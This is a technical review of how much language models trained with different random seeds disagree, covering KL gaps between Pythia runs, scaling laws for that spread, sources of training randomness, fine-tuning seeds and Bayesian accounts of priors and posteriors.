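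An average over running text could understate how far two runs differ on questions of fact, because the answers are usually nouns, names or numbers, while running text is full of commas, articles and word endings. This may not hold for every question, since a famous name after a clear question may be as predictable as a word ending.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that difficult tokens account for a growing share of the disagreement between Pythia runs as model size increases. They grouped tokens by how uncertain a fixed reference model was about them, so that each group contained the same tokens at every size. Spread fell with size in every group, but more slowly in the groups where the reference model was more uncertain.

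Spread also depends on the subject of the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested runs on 32 passages each of chemical formulas, chess games, folk tunes in a text notation and formal mathematical proofs. Spread was higher on these than on web text, in some cases several times higher. In pairs of Qwen models, spread fell substantially as the context grew to about 16 tokens, then changed only slightly up to 32,768 tokens. Families of repeated runs showed similar trends. These contexts were just the preceding text, so the result doesn't show how runs would respond to a prompt that contained strong evidence about a question.

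### The gap in bits per byte

Kishino and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the final checkpoints of the 410M runs, excluding seeds 3 and 4, from the probabilities the models gave to whole passages of the Pile. The median between runs was 0.12 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 0.007, so all pairs were about equally far apart. The original Pythia model was on average 0.11 bits per byte from the seven others, which is at least 15% of the text's entropy of at most about 0.71 bits per byte.

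Their other Pythia figures show how large this is:

| Models compared | KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One 410M run, steps 100,000 and 101,000 | 0.023 |
| One 410M run, steps 10,000 and 11,000 | 0.069 |
| Two 410M runs, final checkpoints | 0.11–0.12 |
| 1B and 1.4B models | 0.15 |
| 410M and 1B models | 0.28 |
| 410M and 6.9B models | 1.7 |

Changing the seed changes next-token probabilities less than changing the model's size does, even for the closest pair of sizes. But it changes them about five times as much as 1,000 more training steps late in a run.

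Training for longer would not close the gap between runs either. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the KL from the starting point grew only as the number of steps to the power of 0.15, so ten times as many steps multiplied it by about 1.4. If 1,000 steps produce a KL of about 0.02, then 10,000 steps produce about 0.03, a quarter of the gap between two runs. The weights kept drifting, and their squared distance from the starting point grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The weights can change this much while the probabilities barely change because many different sets of weights compute the same probabilities. Along with the self-comparison of multiple-choice answers, this indicates that late in training each run stays near its own set of probabilities, some distance from those of the other runs.

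A Pythia token averages 4.7 bytes in the web text that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used. If tokens in the Pile passages are about as long, the gap of 0.11 bits per byte is about half a bit per token. For comparison, two runs that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 have a KL divergence of 0.39 bits, averaged over both directions. But a few large disagreements may account for much of the half bit.

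A different method, applied to different texts, also gives a gap of around 0.1 bits per byte between runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread of eight 410M Pythia runs from their full next-token distributions on web pages collected in August 2026. Corrected for the number of runs, the spread was 0.030 nats (0.043 bits) per byte. The KL divergence between two runs is about twice the corrected spread when their predictions are close, which gives about 0.09 bits per byte.

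Kishino and colleagues also report a median KL of 0.44 bits per byte between models and their 8-bit quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer digits, and 0.40 between base models and their fine-tuned versions. These figures cannot be compared directly with the one for the 410M Pythia runs, because they come from different models. The quantisation figure comes from 50 popular models, including members of the Llama and Mistral families, and the fine-tuning figure comes from 66 other pairs. The quantisation figure is nearly four times the one for the Pythia runs, but this does not show that compressing a model changes its probabilities more than retraining it from scratch. A fair comparison would require quantising or fine-tuning the Pythia runs, or retraining one of the popular models with a new seed.

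### The two unstable runs

Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers in accuracy, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. In both runs, the loss jumped suddenly during training and benchmark performance dropped. Statistics of their weights, such as how much the weights varied, began to differ from those of the other runs long before the benchmark scores did. Kishino and colleagues found that the final probabilities of these two runs were significantly further from those of the other runs, and excluded both.

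Fehlauer and colleagues include seed 3 in their sample and do not mention that it is an outlier. It is in four of their ten pairs at 410M. If those four pairs had twice the KL of the others at the end of training, the average would be 40% higher than for ordinary pairs. If they had three times the KL, it would be 80% higher.

The error makes the 410M runs look less alike than they normally are. The conclusion that larger models reconverge more strongly therefore still holds, since removing seed 3 should strengthen it. The finding of four phases also holds, because they appear at the smaller sizes too, where no run had such a jump. However, one can't infer the exact level of agreement at 410M from this sample.

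Whether to exclude such runs depends on the question. Two of the ten 410M runs went wrong, so someone who repeated this recipe once would have a real chance of seeing a much larger difference. But a developer who saw the loss jump might well discard or restart the run, in which case the figure for stable runs is relevant.

The choice of which runs to include also affects estimates of how disagreement changes with model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues dropped any Pythia run whose loss exceeded the median for its size by more than 0.01 nats per byte, which left eight runs at 410M parameters and six at 14M. When they put the high-loss runs back, disagreement fell faster as model size increased.

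### Larger models

If larger models gave closer probabilities from run to run, the problem might shrink as the technology advances. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this by fitting a power law to the spread:

spread ∝ N^(−γ)

Here N is the number of weights, and the exponent γ determines how fast the spread falls. Besides Pythia, the study used repeated runs from two other public sources, DataDecide and Delphi. DataDecide is a collection of models trained on different datasets, including C4 (cleaned web text) and Dolma (web text, books, code and other sources). Delphi is a family of models from Marin, an open training project. The study also paired models of similar size from two generations of Qwen.

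The percentages and factors below follow from the fitted exponents. For an exponent γ, increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies the spread by 10^(−γ), and halving the spread takes 2^(1/γ) times as many weights.

| Family | Sizes fitted | γ | Spread removed by 10 times the weights | Factor needed to halve the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 447M–9.7B | 0.200 | 37% | 32 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 76M–1.28B | 0.162 | 31% | 72 |
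| DataDecide, Dolma | 191M–1.28B | 0.152 | 30% | 96 |
| Pythia | 14M–405M | 0.138 | 27% | 152 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 543M–14.8B | 0.118 | 24% | 356 |

Across all five families, a model ten times larger has 24% to 37% less spread, and halving the spread takes between 32 and about 356 times as many weights. The spread falls most slowly in the Qwen pairs, which differ in training data and recipe as well as in their random starts. For repeated runs alone, a model ten times larger has 27% to 37% less spread, and halving the spread takes 32 to 152 times as many weights.

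The factors in the last column are extrapolations, because no family spans a wide enough range of sizes for the corrected spread to halve under its own law. Pythia has the widest range, a factor of 29, over which the spread fell by 37%, from 0.047 to 0.030 nats per byte. In Delphi, it fell by 48% over a factor of 22.

Delphi's steeper decline may not be due to size alone. Its training budgets ranged from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens, whereas every Pythia model trained on the same 300 billion. Pythia therefore gives the cleaner estimate of the effect of size alone, although including the high-loss runs raises its exponent from 0.138 to 0.169.

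The law also fails for very small models. In DataDecide's C4 family, the spread did not shrink between 7 million weights (0.038 nats per byte) and 29 million (0.039). The fit excludes both sizes.

Disagreement falls more slowly than error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that, in the same public families, the part of the loss that a perfect model could avoid falls with exponents of 0.191 to 0.313. Unlike the exponents for disagreement, these values depend on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss.

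### The largest repeated runs

Van der Wal and colleagues list earlier sets of repeated runs. The largest models in that list are ten Llama 2 models with seven billion weights each, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 on 210 billion tokens of text. Madaan and colleagues analysed 21 intermediate checkpoints but did not release them, so other researchers cannot compute how the KL or spread between these runs changed during training. Two public Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights are labelled as having different seeds, but one has no documentation, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left the pair out of their fits.

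The three Delphi models with 9.7 billion weights appear to be the largest repeated runs whose probabilities researchers have compared. Their corrected spread was 0.016 nats per byte, a little over half that of the 410M Pythia runs on the same web pages, which implies a KL between runs of about 0.05 bits per byte. This estimate uses only three pairs of runs, so it is less certain than one from ten runs would be, but it is close to the trend of the smaller Delphi models.

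Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared much larger models, up to DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, with 671 billion weights each. These successive releases share their early training, so the difference between them does not come from a new random seed.

No published comparison tests the law at the size of the largest current models, so one can only extrapolate. If the law held at a trillion weights, about 100 times as many as the largest Delphi model has, repeated runs would still have 40% to 53% of that model's spread.

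## Which sources of randomness in training cause the differences

A new seed changes the starting weights, the order of the data, the packing of documents into sequences and, in some recipes, random operations during training. Hardware can add small rounding differences that no seed controls. To separate these sources, researchers vary one and hold the others fixed. In pretraining, two runs that differ in almost any one source usually end up about as far apart as two that differ in all of them. The distance between runs depends much more on how long they train separately than on which source differs.

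### How one changed bit spreads

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 models for each source of randomness they tested. They used two small networks, a classifier that sorts photographs into ten categories with 90% accuracy and a language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. They measured how often pairs of models disagreed.

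| What varied between models | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| Order of the data | 10.6% | not tested |
| Hardware rounding | 10.5% | not tested |
| Random operations such as dropout | not tested | 17.3% |
| All the sources above that apply | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% | 17.7% |

Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. The one-bit change is the smallest that a computer can make to a weight, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

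One pair of image classifiers that started a single bit apart differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 points after the second and 10.42 points after the third. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate. But models that start one bit apart still disagree on about one image in ten, as the table shows.

The difference grows because each update depends on the current weights. Training moves two networks with slightly different weights in slightly different directions, which can widen the gap. In an invented example, a gap of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that grew by 10% at each step would reach 0.01 after about 176 steps, which is less than two passes through the classifier's data. The growth has a limit because both networks must fit the same data. Once two runs have separated as far as they can, a second source of randomness adds little further difference,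 which would explain why the rows of the table hardly differ.

Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change altered none of the test-image predictions of linear models, which have no hidden layers. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable. However, a one-bit change doesn't always cause as much disagreement as varying all the sources of randomness. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, it led to disagreement on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when all the sources varied.

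*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small changes during an early "chaotic" phase of training reliably separate otherwise identical runs, and that this effect shrinks quickly the later the change is made. Summers and Dinneen had found a slower decline. When they trained image classifiers identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then introduced randomness, the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a different data order pushes two runs apart at every step, whereas a tiny one-off change has to grow by itself.

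### Hardware rounding and exact copies

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 when added from left to right, but 1.01 when the two small numbers are added first. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and some fast routines combine the parts in an order that varies from one execution to the next. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. Switching to routines that always give the same result made their training about 15% slower.

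Rounding does not have to vary between runs, though. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Giles Thomas (2026) trained a GPT-2-style model with 163 million weights twice from the same seed, on two different rented machines more than a month apart. Each run processed 3.26 billion tokens, and the two sets of weights were identical in every bit. Thomas had not switched on the software's deterministic settings, although he had needed them to reproduce the fine-tuning of another model. Whether rounding varies therefore depends on the software and hardware, so researchers have to check each setup.

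Such copies agree perfectly because they are the same training run computed twice. Their agreement shows that the procedure is reproducible, but not how much the training data determine a model's probabilities.

### Starting weights, data order and packing

Thomas also tried to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of randomness during training, which in his recipe came mainly from dropout. When only the randomness during training changed, three runs had test losses of 3.692, 3.681 and 3.681, a standard deviation of 0.006. When only the starting weights changed, the losses were 3.681, 3.674 and 3.664, a standard deviation of 0.009. (Thomas gives 0.009 and 0.012, but these figures omit the division by the number of runs.) He concludes that most of the variation comes from the starting weights, but acknowledges that the test is not rigorous. Three runs per group are too few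 to support this conclusion, because a difference this large would often arise by chance even if both sources mattered equally.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a similar test with five models in each group, each with 300 million weights and trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added up, the last figure would be about 0.0105.

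Variation in loss is only indirect evidence about agreement, but the same study also pooled the models' predictions, and the improvement from pooling does reflect disagreement. Varying only the data order or only the starting weights gave most of this improvement, and data order contributed more.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread between runs of their byte-level models. Pairs that differed in both starting weights and data order had, on average, only about 4% more spread than pairs that differed in starting weights alone. But pairs that shared their starting weights and the first 0.5% of training, and differed only in the order of the remaining data, still had 90% to 104% of the spread of fully independent runs. Either source alone produces nearly the whole difference, so one can't assign a percentage to each.

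None of these experiments varied packing by itself. For the PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues changed it together with the starting weights and the batches. Changing only the packing would probably be enough to make two runs differ, since very small changes can do so, but this is an inference from the other sources of randomness.

### Runs that share part of their training

Full runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes train one model part of the way and then continue it several times with different data orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much disagreement this method, called late branching, preserves. They saved a parent model after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes of training text per weight, out of a final 200. From each saved point they trained a branch on the remaining data in a new order, and they compared the spread between parent and branch with the spread between independent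 runs. The results fit a power law:

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Here b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total. For a branch halfway through training, b/T is 0.5, and 0.5^0.445 is 0.735. Multiplying by 0.857 gives 0.63, so the pair loses 63% of the spread between independent runs. For a branch at 90% of training, 0.9^0.445 is 0.954, and multiplying by 0.857 gives a loss of 82%.

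| Share of training in common | Spread lost, by the formula | Spread lost, measured at six model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | −4% to 10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 3% to 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 28% to 34% |
| 50% | 63% | not measured |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62% to 75% |
| 90% | 82% | not measured |

The two columns of results need not match exactly, because the formula is based on recent web pages and the measurements in the table on another set of web text. The figure for 90% is an extrapolation and may well be too low, because the formula gives only an 86% reduction in spread for two models that share all of their training. Such models are identical, so the reduction must be 100%. The evidence is also limited, because all the models are small and there is only one parent and one independent comparison run at each size.

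The early part of training accounts for a large share of the disagreement. By the formula, sharing the first 10% of training removes 31% of the spread, while moving the branch point from 50% to 90% removes only another 19 percentage points. The final weights of parent and branch were also less correlated when the branch started earlier, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.58 for the earliest branches and 0.94 to 0.97 for the latest.

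Late branching is therefore a poor way to measure the variation between runs. Sharing half of training saves a quarter of the computing for a pair of models, but the pair shows only 37% of the spread between independent runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that dividing the measured spread by this fraction, here 0.37, could estimate the full spread. They have not validated this correction, and it magnifies any error when the fraction is small.

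LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the spread further. It freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices that modify them, so it is a popular way to create several versions of a model with little compute. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of LoRA adapters from the latest branch point, on the same remaining data. The spread between these pairs was two to four times smaller than between ordinary branches from that point, and 9% to 18% of the spread between independent runs. Larger adapters did not reliably help. The LoRA models also used different optimiser settings, so the restriction to small matrices may not be the only cause.

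### Fine-tuning seeds

Fine-tuning adds more randomness. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three sources for a classifier built on BERT: the starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the fine-tuning data, and dropout. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports large differences in performance between fine-tuning runs that varied only in their seed, especially on small datasets.

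In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) introduced a measure of how seeds affect individual answers. They call it consistency, and it is the proportion of answers on which two fine-tuned models agree. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and averaged consistency over the ten pairs of seeds. The preprint, which lists the authors as Zhou, Savova and Wang, describes the experiment in detail.

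Consistency was 98% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, but only 68% on COPA, which asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. The models averaged 73% accuracy on COPA, and two models with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 61% of the questions, which is close to the observed 68%. Accuracy on COPA also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from fine-tuning runs that largely failed.

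A second measure counts only the items that both models answer correctly. The preprint's figure of 52% for MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same, cannot be right. The preprint also gives an average accuracy of 90%, and at that accuracy pairs of models must both be right on at least 81% of the items, on average. Tasks with more training data tended to have higher consistency, but the correlation was only 0.41 across the 13 tasks.

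These measures ignore probabilities. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) compares probabilities from language models that make predictions from tables. A program turns each row into text of the form "The [column name] is [value]", and the fine-tuned model predicts, for example, a person's credit risk. For each of six datasets, the researchers fine-tuned the open model T0 with 40 seeds on 64, 128 or 512 examples. They then compared models with similar accuracy, using a tolerance of two percentage points.

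On average, two models disagreed on 2% to 11% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of examples. At least two of the 40 models conflicted on 6% to 29% of cases. The gap between the highest and lowest probability for a case averaged between 0.05 and 0.31. More examples did not reliably improve agreement. On a dataset about cars, the share of cases with conflicts fell from 19% with 64 examples to 8% with 512, but on one about heart disease it rose from 6% to 18%.

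### Predicting consistency without retraining

Fine-tuning 40 models to find which predictions are fragile takes a lot of compute. Hamman and colleagues propose a measure called local stability that estimates fragility from a single model. It relies on a pattern they saw when fine-tuning models on simple two-dimensional data. Each model had small irregular patches where its prediction changed abruptly, in different places for each seed. If one model's predictions fluctuate close to a case, another model may well have a patch on the case itself.

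The method adds small random changes to the numerical representation of an input x, which gives k neighbouring points xᵢ. If f is the probability the model gives to its predicted answer, then

local stability = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

The first term is high when the model is confident throughout the neighbourhood. The second term subtracts the average difference between the neighbours' probabilities and the original. If a model gives one case a probability of 0.90 and gives three neighbours 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92, the neighbours average 0.90 and differ from the original by 0.013 on average, so the local stability is about 0.89. If the model still gave the original case 0.90 but gave the neighbours 0.95, 0.50 and 0.35, the neighbours' average would be 0.60, the mean difference 0.33 and the local stability 0.27.

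Hamman and colleagues used 30 neighbours and compared the scores with the results of retraining. On the Adult income dataset, local stability from one model had a rank correlation of 0.96 (ignoring the sign) with the disagreement among models fine-tuned on 128 examples, compared with 0.62 for the model's own probability. The advantage was larger on the car data (0.91 against 0.26), but it nearly vanished on a diabetes dataset (0.95 against 0.93), and local stability did slightly worse on German credit data (0.54 against 0.57). In a separate test on the Adult data, fine-tuning 100 models took 456 minutes and evaluating them took another 95. Local stability needed only one model, which took under five minutes to train, and 19 minutes of evaluation.

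The paper also proves that, for sufficiently large margins ε, the average prediction over all the possible fine-tuned models is at least the local stability minus ε with probability at least 1 − exp(−kε²/32), where k is the number of neighbours. The proof assumes, among other things, that the fine-tuned models vary without bias around a common target. With 30 neighbours the guarantee is too weak to be useful, since even for a margin of 0.5 the guaranteed probability is only 21%. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 with 95% probability would require about 9,600 neighbours. The main evidence for the method is therefore the measured correlations.

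On a larger dataset about hospital readmissions, 20% of predictions had a probability of at least 0.75 but a local stability below 0.75. Hamman and colleagues describe these predictions as confident but unstable. They did not check this by retraining 40 models, which would have taken more than five days, so it is unknown how many of these predictions would change with another seed.

### A new base model or a new fine-tuning

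In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) varied the random seed in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which allows a direct comparison of the two stages. They pretrained BERT with ten seeds at each of five sizes, then fine-tuned each resulting base model five times on each task. On MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, two models fine-tuned from the same base with different seeds disagreed on 7.2% to 8.6% of the questions, depending on size. Models fine-tuned from different bases disagreed on 10.1% to 10.7%. Overall accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

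Most of the disagreement therefore came from fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by splitting the variance in whether a model answers a question correctly into the parts due to fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds. In the smallest models, fine-tuning seeds contributed 0.036 and pretraining seeds 0.017. In the largest, they contributed 0.043 and 0.007. Across all their tasks and two ways of scoring the answers, fine-tuning variance was two to eight times pretraining variance, and the ratio was higher for larger models.

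The pretraining seed can matter more than the fine-tuning seed when a test differs from the fine-tuning data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds and were then fine-tuned in the same way. They reached similar pretraining losses, but their accuracy on test items unlike the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the base models with fourteen seeds each, changing the fine-tuning seed usually affected this accuracy much less than changing the base model. Only base models on the boundary between success and failure were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed. Accuracy on items similar to the fine-tuning data did not predict which base models would succeed on the dissimilar ones.

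*Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied reward models, which score another model's replies during training. It also found that ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds are more diverse than ensembles whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, and that they generalise better. One likely reason is that fine-tuning usually leaves the weights close to where they started, as *Diverse Lottery Tickets* points out.

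Fine-tuning one base model many times cannot show how much full training runs vary, because all the resulting models share one pretraining seed. On MNLI, such a study would miss 14% of the variance in correctness for the largest BERT models and 32% for the smallest. On the unfamiliar items in the 2026 experiment, it could miss most of the variation. A researcher with only one base model cannot tell how much variation the study misses.

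Fine-tuning one base model with more seeds does not reduce the variance that comes from pretraining. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often models trained with the large BERT recipe answer a typical MNLI question correctly. If they fine-tune one base fifty times, the variance of the estimate is 0.007 + 0.043/50, or about 0.0079. If they fine-tune ten bases once each, it is (0.007 + 0.043)/10, or 0.005, with a fifth as many fine-tuned models. Pretraining ten bases takes far more compute, so public collections such as the PolyPythias are useful.

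The right design depends on the question. A hospital that will fine-tune a particular base model needs to know how much the predictions depend on the fine-tuning seed, and it can measure this by fine-tuning that model repeatedly with different seeds. But to find out how closely models trained on the same data agree in their probabilities, a researcher needs models that were each pretrained separately from scratch.

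## How the choice of prior affects agreement

Learners trained on the same data can give different probabilities because of chance in training, but also because they started with different priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing any data. More data usually reduces the disagreement caused by priors, but it can do so slowly, and for some pairs of priors the disagreement never disappears.

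### Two learners and one coin

Suppose two learners watch the same coin tosses. Each starts with a prior over the coin's bias, its long-run share of heads, and updates it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each bias by the probability of the observed tosses under that bias and rescales the results. The first learner's prior, Beta(1,1), treats every bias as equally likely. The second learner's prior, Beta(10,10), favours biases near one half. A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a record of *a* imaginary heads and *b* imaginary tails, so the probability of heads on the next toss is

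(a + heads) / (a + b + tosses)

After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the first learner puts the probability of heads at 8/12, or 0.667, and the second puts it at 17/30, or 0.567. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they put it at 0.700 and 0.696. The second learner's 20 imaginary tosses make up two thirds of its total after 10 real tosses, but only 2% after 1,000. Both learners have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and whether one prior is more rational is a separate, philosophical question.

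In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when such differences vanish. Let P and Q be two learners' priors over endless sequences of observations. The theorem assumes absolute continuity, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that the learners' probabilities for the whole future then merge, so the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero. This happens with probability one according to Q. If the condition also holds in the other direction, merging has probability one according to both learners. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the condition as agreement between the learners on which events are possible.

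The two coin priors meet this condition, because both allow every bias between 0 and 1. But a learner who is certain the coin is fair will give heads a probability of 0.5 after any result, even 700 heads in 1,000 tosses.

*Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that predictions of the near future can merge under weaker conditions. If the coin is fair, the Beta(1,1) learner's probability of heads on the next toss approaches 0.5, the certain learner's probability. But the two never agree about the whole future. The certain learner gives probability one to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half, while the Beta(1,1) learner gives this probability zero, as it does for any other exact share. The weaker kind of merging is more relevant to language models because they predict one token at a time.

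The theorem gives no rate of convergence. A learner with the prior Beta(1000,1000) also meets the condition, but after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it gives heads a probability of 1,700/3,000, or 0.567, the same probability the Beta(10,10) learner gave after ten tosses. For any amount of data, some priors whose predictions will eventually merge still give very different probabilities.

### What acts as a prior in a network

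Developers rarely write down a prior for a neural network, but choosing its starting weights at random implies one, because each setting of the weights gives a function from inputs to outputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the prior probability of a function as the chance that random starting weights produce it. This prior depends on the architecture and on the distribution of the starting weights.

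A network with a single unit is small enough to work out by hand. Its input x is 0 or 1, and it answers "yes" if wx + b is positive, where the weights w and b are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. The unit can compute four functions, with these prior probabilities:

| Function | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 3/8 |
| Always "no" | 3/8 |
| "Yes" only for input 1 | 1/8 |
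| "Yes" only for input 0 | 1/8 |

The two functions that ignore the input are three times as probable as the two that use it. Suppose the only training example has the answer "no" for input 0. This leaves "always no" and "yes only for input 1", with posterior (updated) probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the probability of "yes" for input 1 is 0.25. If the standard deviation of b were three times as large, this probability would be 0.10.

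The architecture also determines which functions the prior rules out. A single unit of this kind with two inputs cannot output "yes" when exactly one input is 1 and "no" otherwise. That function therefore has a prior probability of zero, so no amount of data can raise its probability.

According to earlier work that Mingard and colleagues cite, random weights in larger networks strongly favour simple functions. For a common type of network, any reasonable distribution of starting weights gave much the same prior.

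Regularisation, which discourages some solutions during training, can also act as a prior. The usual form, weight decay, penalises large weights, often by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the loss. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior density. For a bell-curve prior with standard deviation σ, each weight w adds w²/(2σ²) nats, apart from a constant. A weight of 2 adds 2 nats if σ is 1 but 0.5 if σ is 2, so stronger weight decay corresponds to a narrower prior.

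The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, has a bias that works like a prior even though it is not part of the loss. Many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and the step size, batch size and stopping point can affect which of them training reaches.

Some researchers also use "prior" for a trained model's preference for certain answer labels, such as "A". This preference results from training, and calibration methods can correct for it.

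### Seeds as draws under one prior

Changing the random seed changes the starting weights but not the distribution they are drawn from, the architecture, the regularisation or the optimiser. A different architecture or weight decay, by contrast, changes the prior. Either change can make two models disagree, so disagreement due to the seed and disagreement due to the prior are easy to confuse.

A Bayesian learner predicting a coin toss averages over all possible biases of the coin, so two Bayesian learners with the same prior and data agree exactly. A training run is more like a learner that draws one bias at random from its posterior and reports it as the probability of heads. With a Beta(1,1) prior, two such draws differ on average by about 0.15 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and by about 0.016 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses.

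Over the same tosses, the gap between the averages of the Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10) learners falls from 0.100 to 0.0035. It falls faster than the difference between draws because it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tosses, while the difference between draws is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. With plenty of data, two draws under one prior can therefore differ much more than the averages under two priors do.

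Averaging over many draws removes the differences between draws but not the difference between priors. Similarly, a large ensemble of models trained with one recipe approaches that recipe's average prediction, and an ensemble trained with another recipe may approach a different one. Adding more seeds to the first ensemble cannot show whether the two averages differ.

### Whether training samples from a posterior

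Mingard and colleagues tested how closely training resembles a random draw from a Bayesian posterior. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one batch of data at a time, and several of its variants. The networks made yes/no classifications of images, film reviews and other data. In each experiment, the researchers trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from random starts, usually stopping each after the first pass through the training data that left it making no errors on that data. They counted how often the trained networks produced each possible labelling of a set of test items.

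For comparison, Mingard and colleagues estimated how probable each labelling would be if one drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they used Gaussian processes, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but they correlated strongly with how often training produced each labelling. They conclude that which functions training finds depends mainly on the network's prior and less on the optimiser.

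One experiment changed the prior by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, to a network that classified pictures of clothing. This raised both the Bayesian probability of the most accurate function found and how often training reached it. Such a change can affect agreement. If a function's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance that two runs both reach it rises from 1% to 4%.

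If training a language model also amounted to sampling from a posterior, the differences between seeds would show how much uncertainty remains after training on the data under one prior. But Mingard and colleagues tested networks on yes/no tasks, where the networks made no training errors. Their results may not apply to language models, which output probabilities and never predict their training text perfectly.

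The claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior also faces theoretical objections. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls it "likely false for real-world neural networks". One reason is mixing time, the time a random process takes to stop depending on its starting point, and another is that SGD's distribution differs from the posterior on small scales. The paper prefers a weaker hypothesis, which requires only that the optimiser choose among low-loss weights reasonably fairly relative to the prior.

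Older work gives conditions under which SGD would sample from a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the noise in the updates would need the right overall scale and the same strength in every direction and at every point. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which approaches a point of low loss and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, this bouncing approximates sampling from a posterior. But language-model training usually lowers the learning rate, which reduces the bouncing. The analysis also describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, and runs with different seeds usually reach different ones.

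Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks when they sampled finite-width networks instead of using the infinite-width approximation. Even at infinite width, a match may require specially designed ensembles. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes one such design, which reproduces the exact Bayesian posterior in this limit.

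The late-branching experiment of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also suggests that training doesn't mix well. If training moved freely through the posterior, models that shared the first half of their training would end up as far apart as independent runs. By the fitted formula, they instead lose most of the spread seen between independent runs. It is therefore safer to treat runs as draws from whatever distribution the training recipe produces, which in some small classifiers resembles a Bayesian posterior.

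### Why more text may not produce agreement

A training corpus contains hundreds of billions of tokens, but most specific contexts are rare, so it resembles a huge collection of different coins, most of them tossed only a few times, more than one long series of tosses. If two learners with the priors Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10) treated each context as a separate coin, their estimates would still differ by 0.1 for a context with 7 "heads" in 10 occurrences, no matter how much other text they had seen.

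An endless supply of new coins can also break the condition of the merging theorem. If someone tosses each coin twice, the first learner is certain that in the long run 33% of the coins will land heads both times, while the second is certain that 26% will, so each has ruled out what the other considers certain. The learners could avoid this by treating the prior as uncertain and learning it from the earlier coins.

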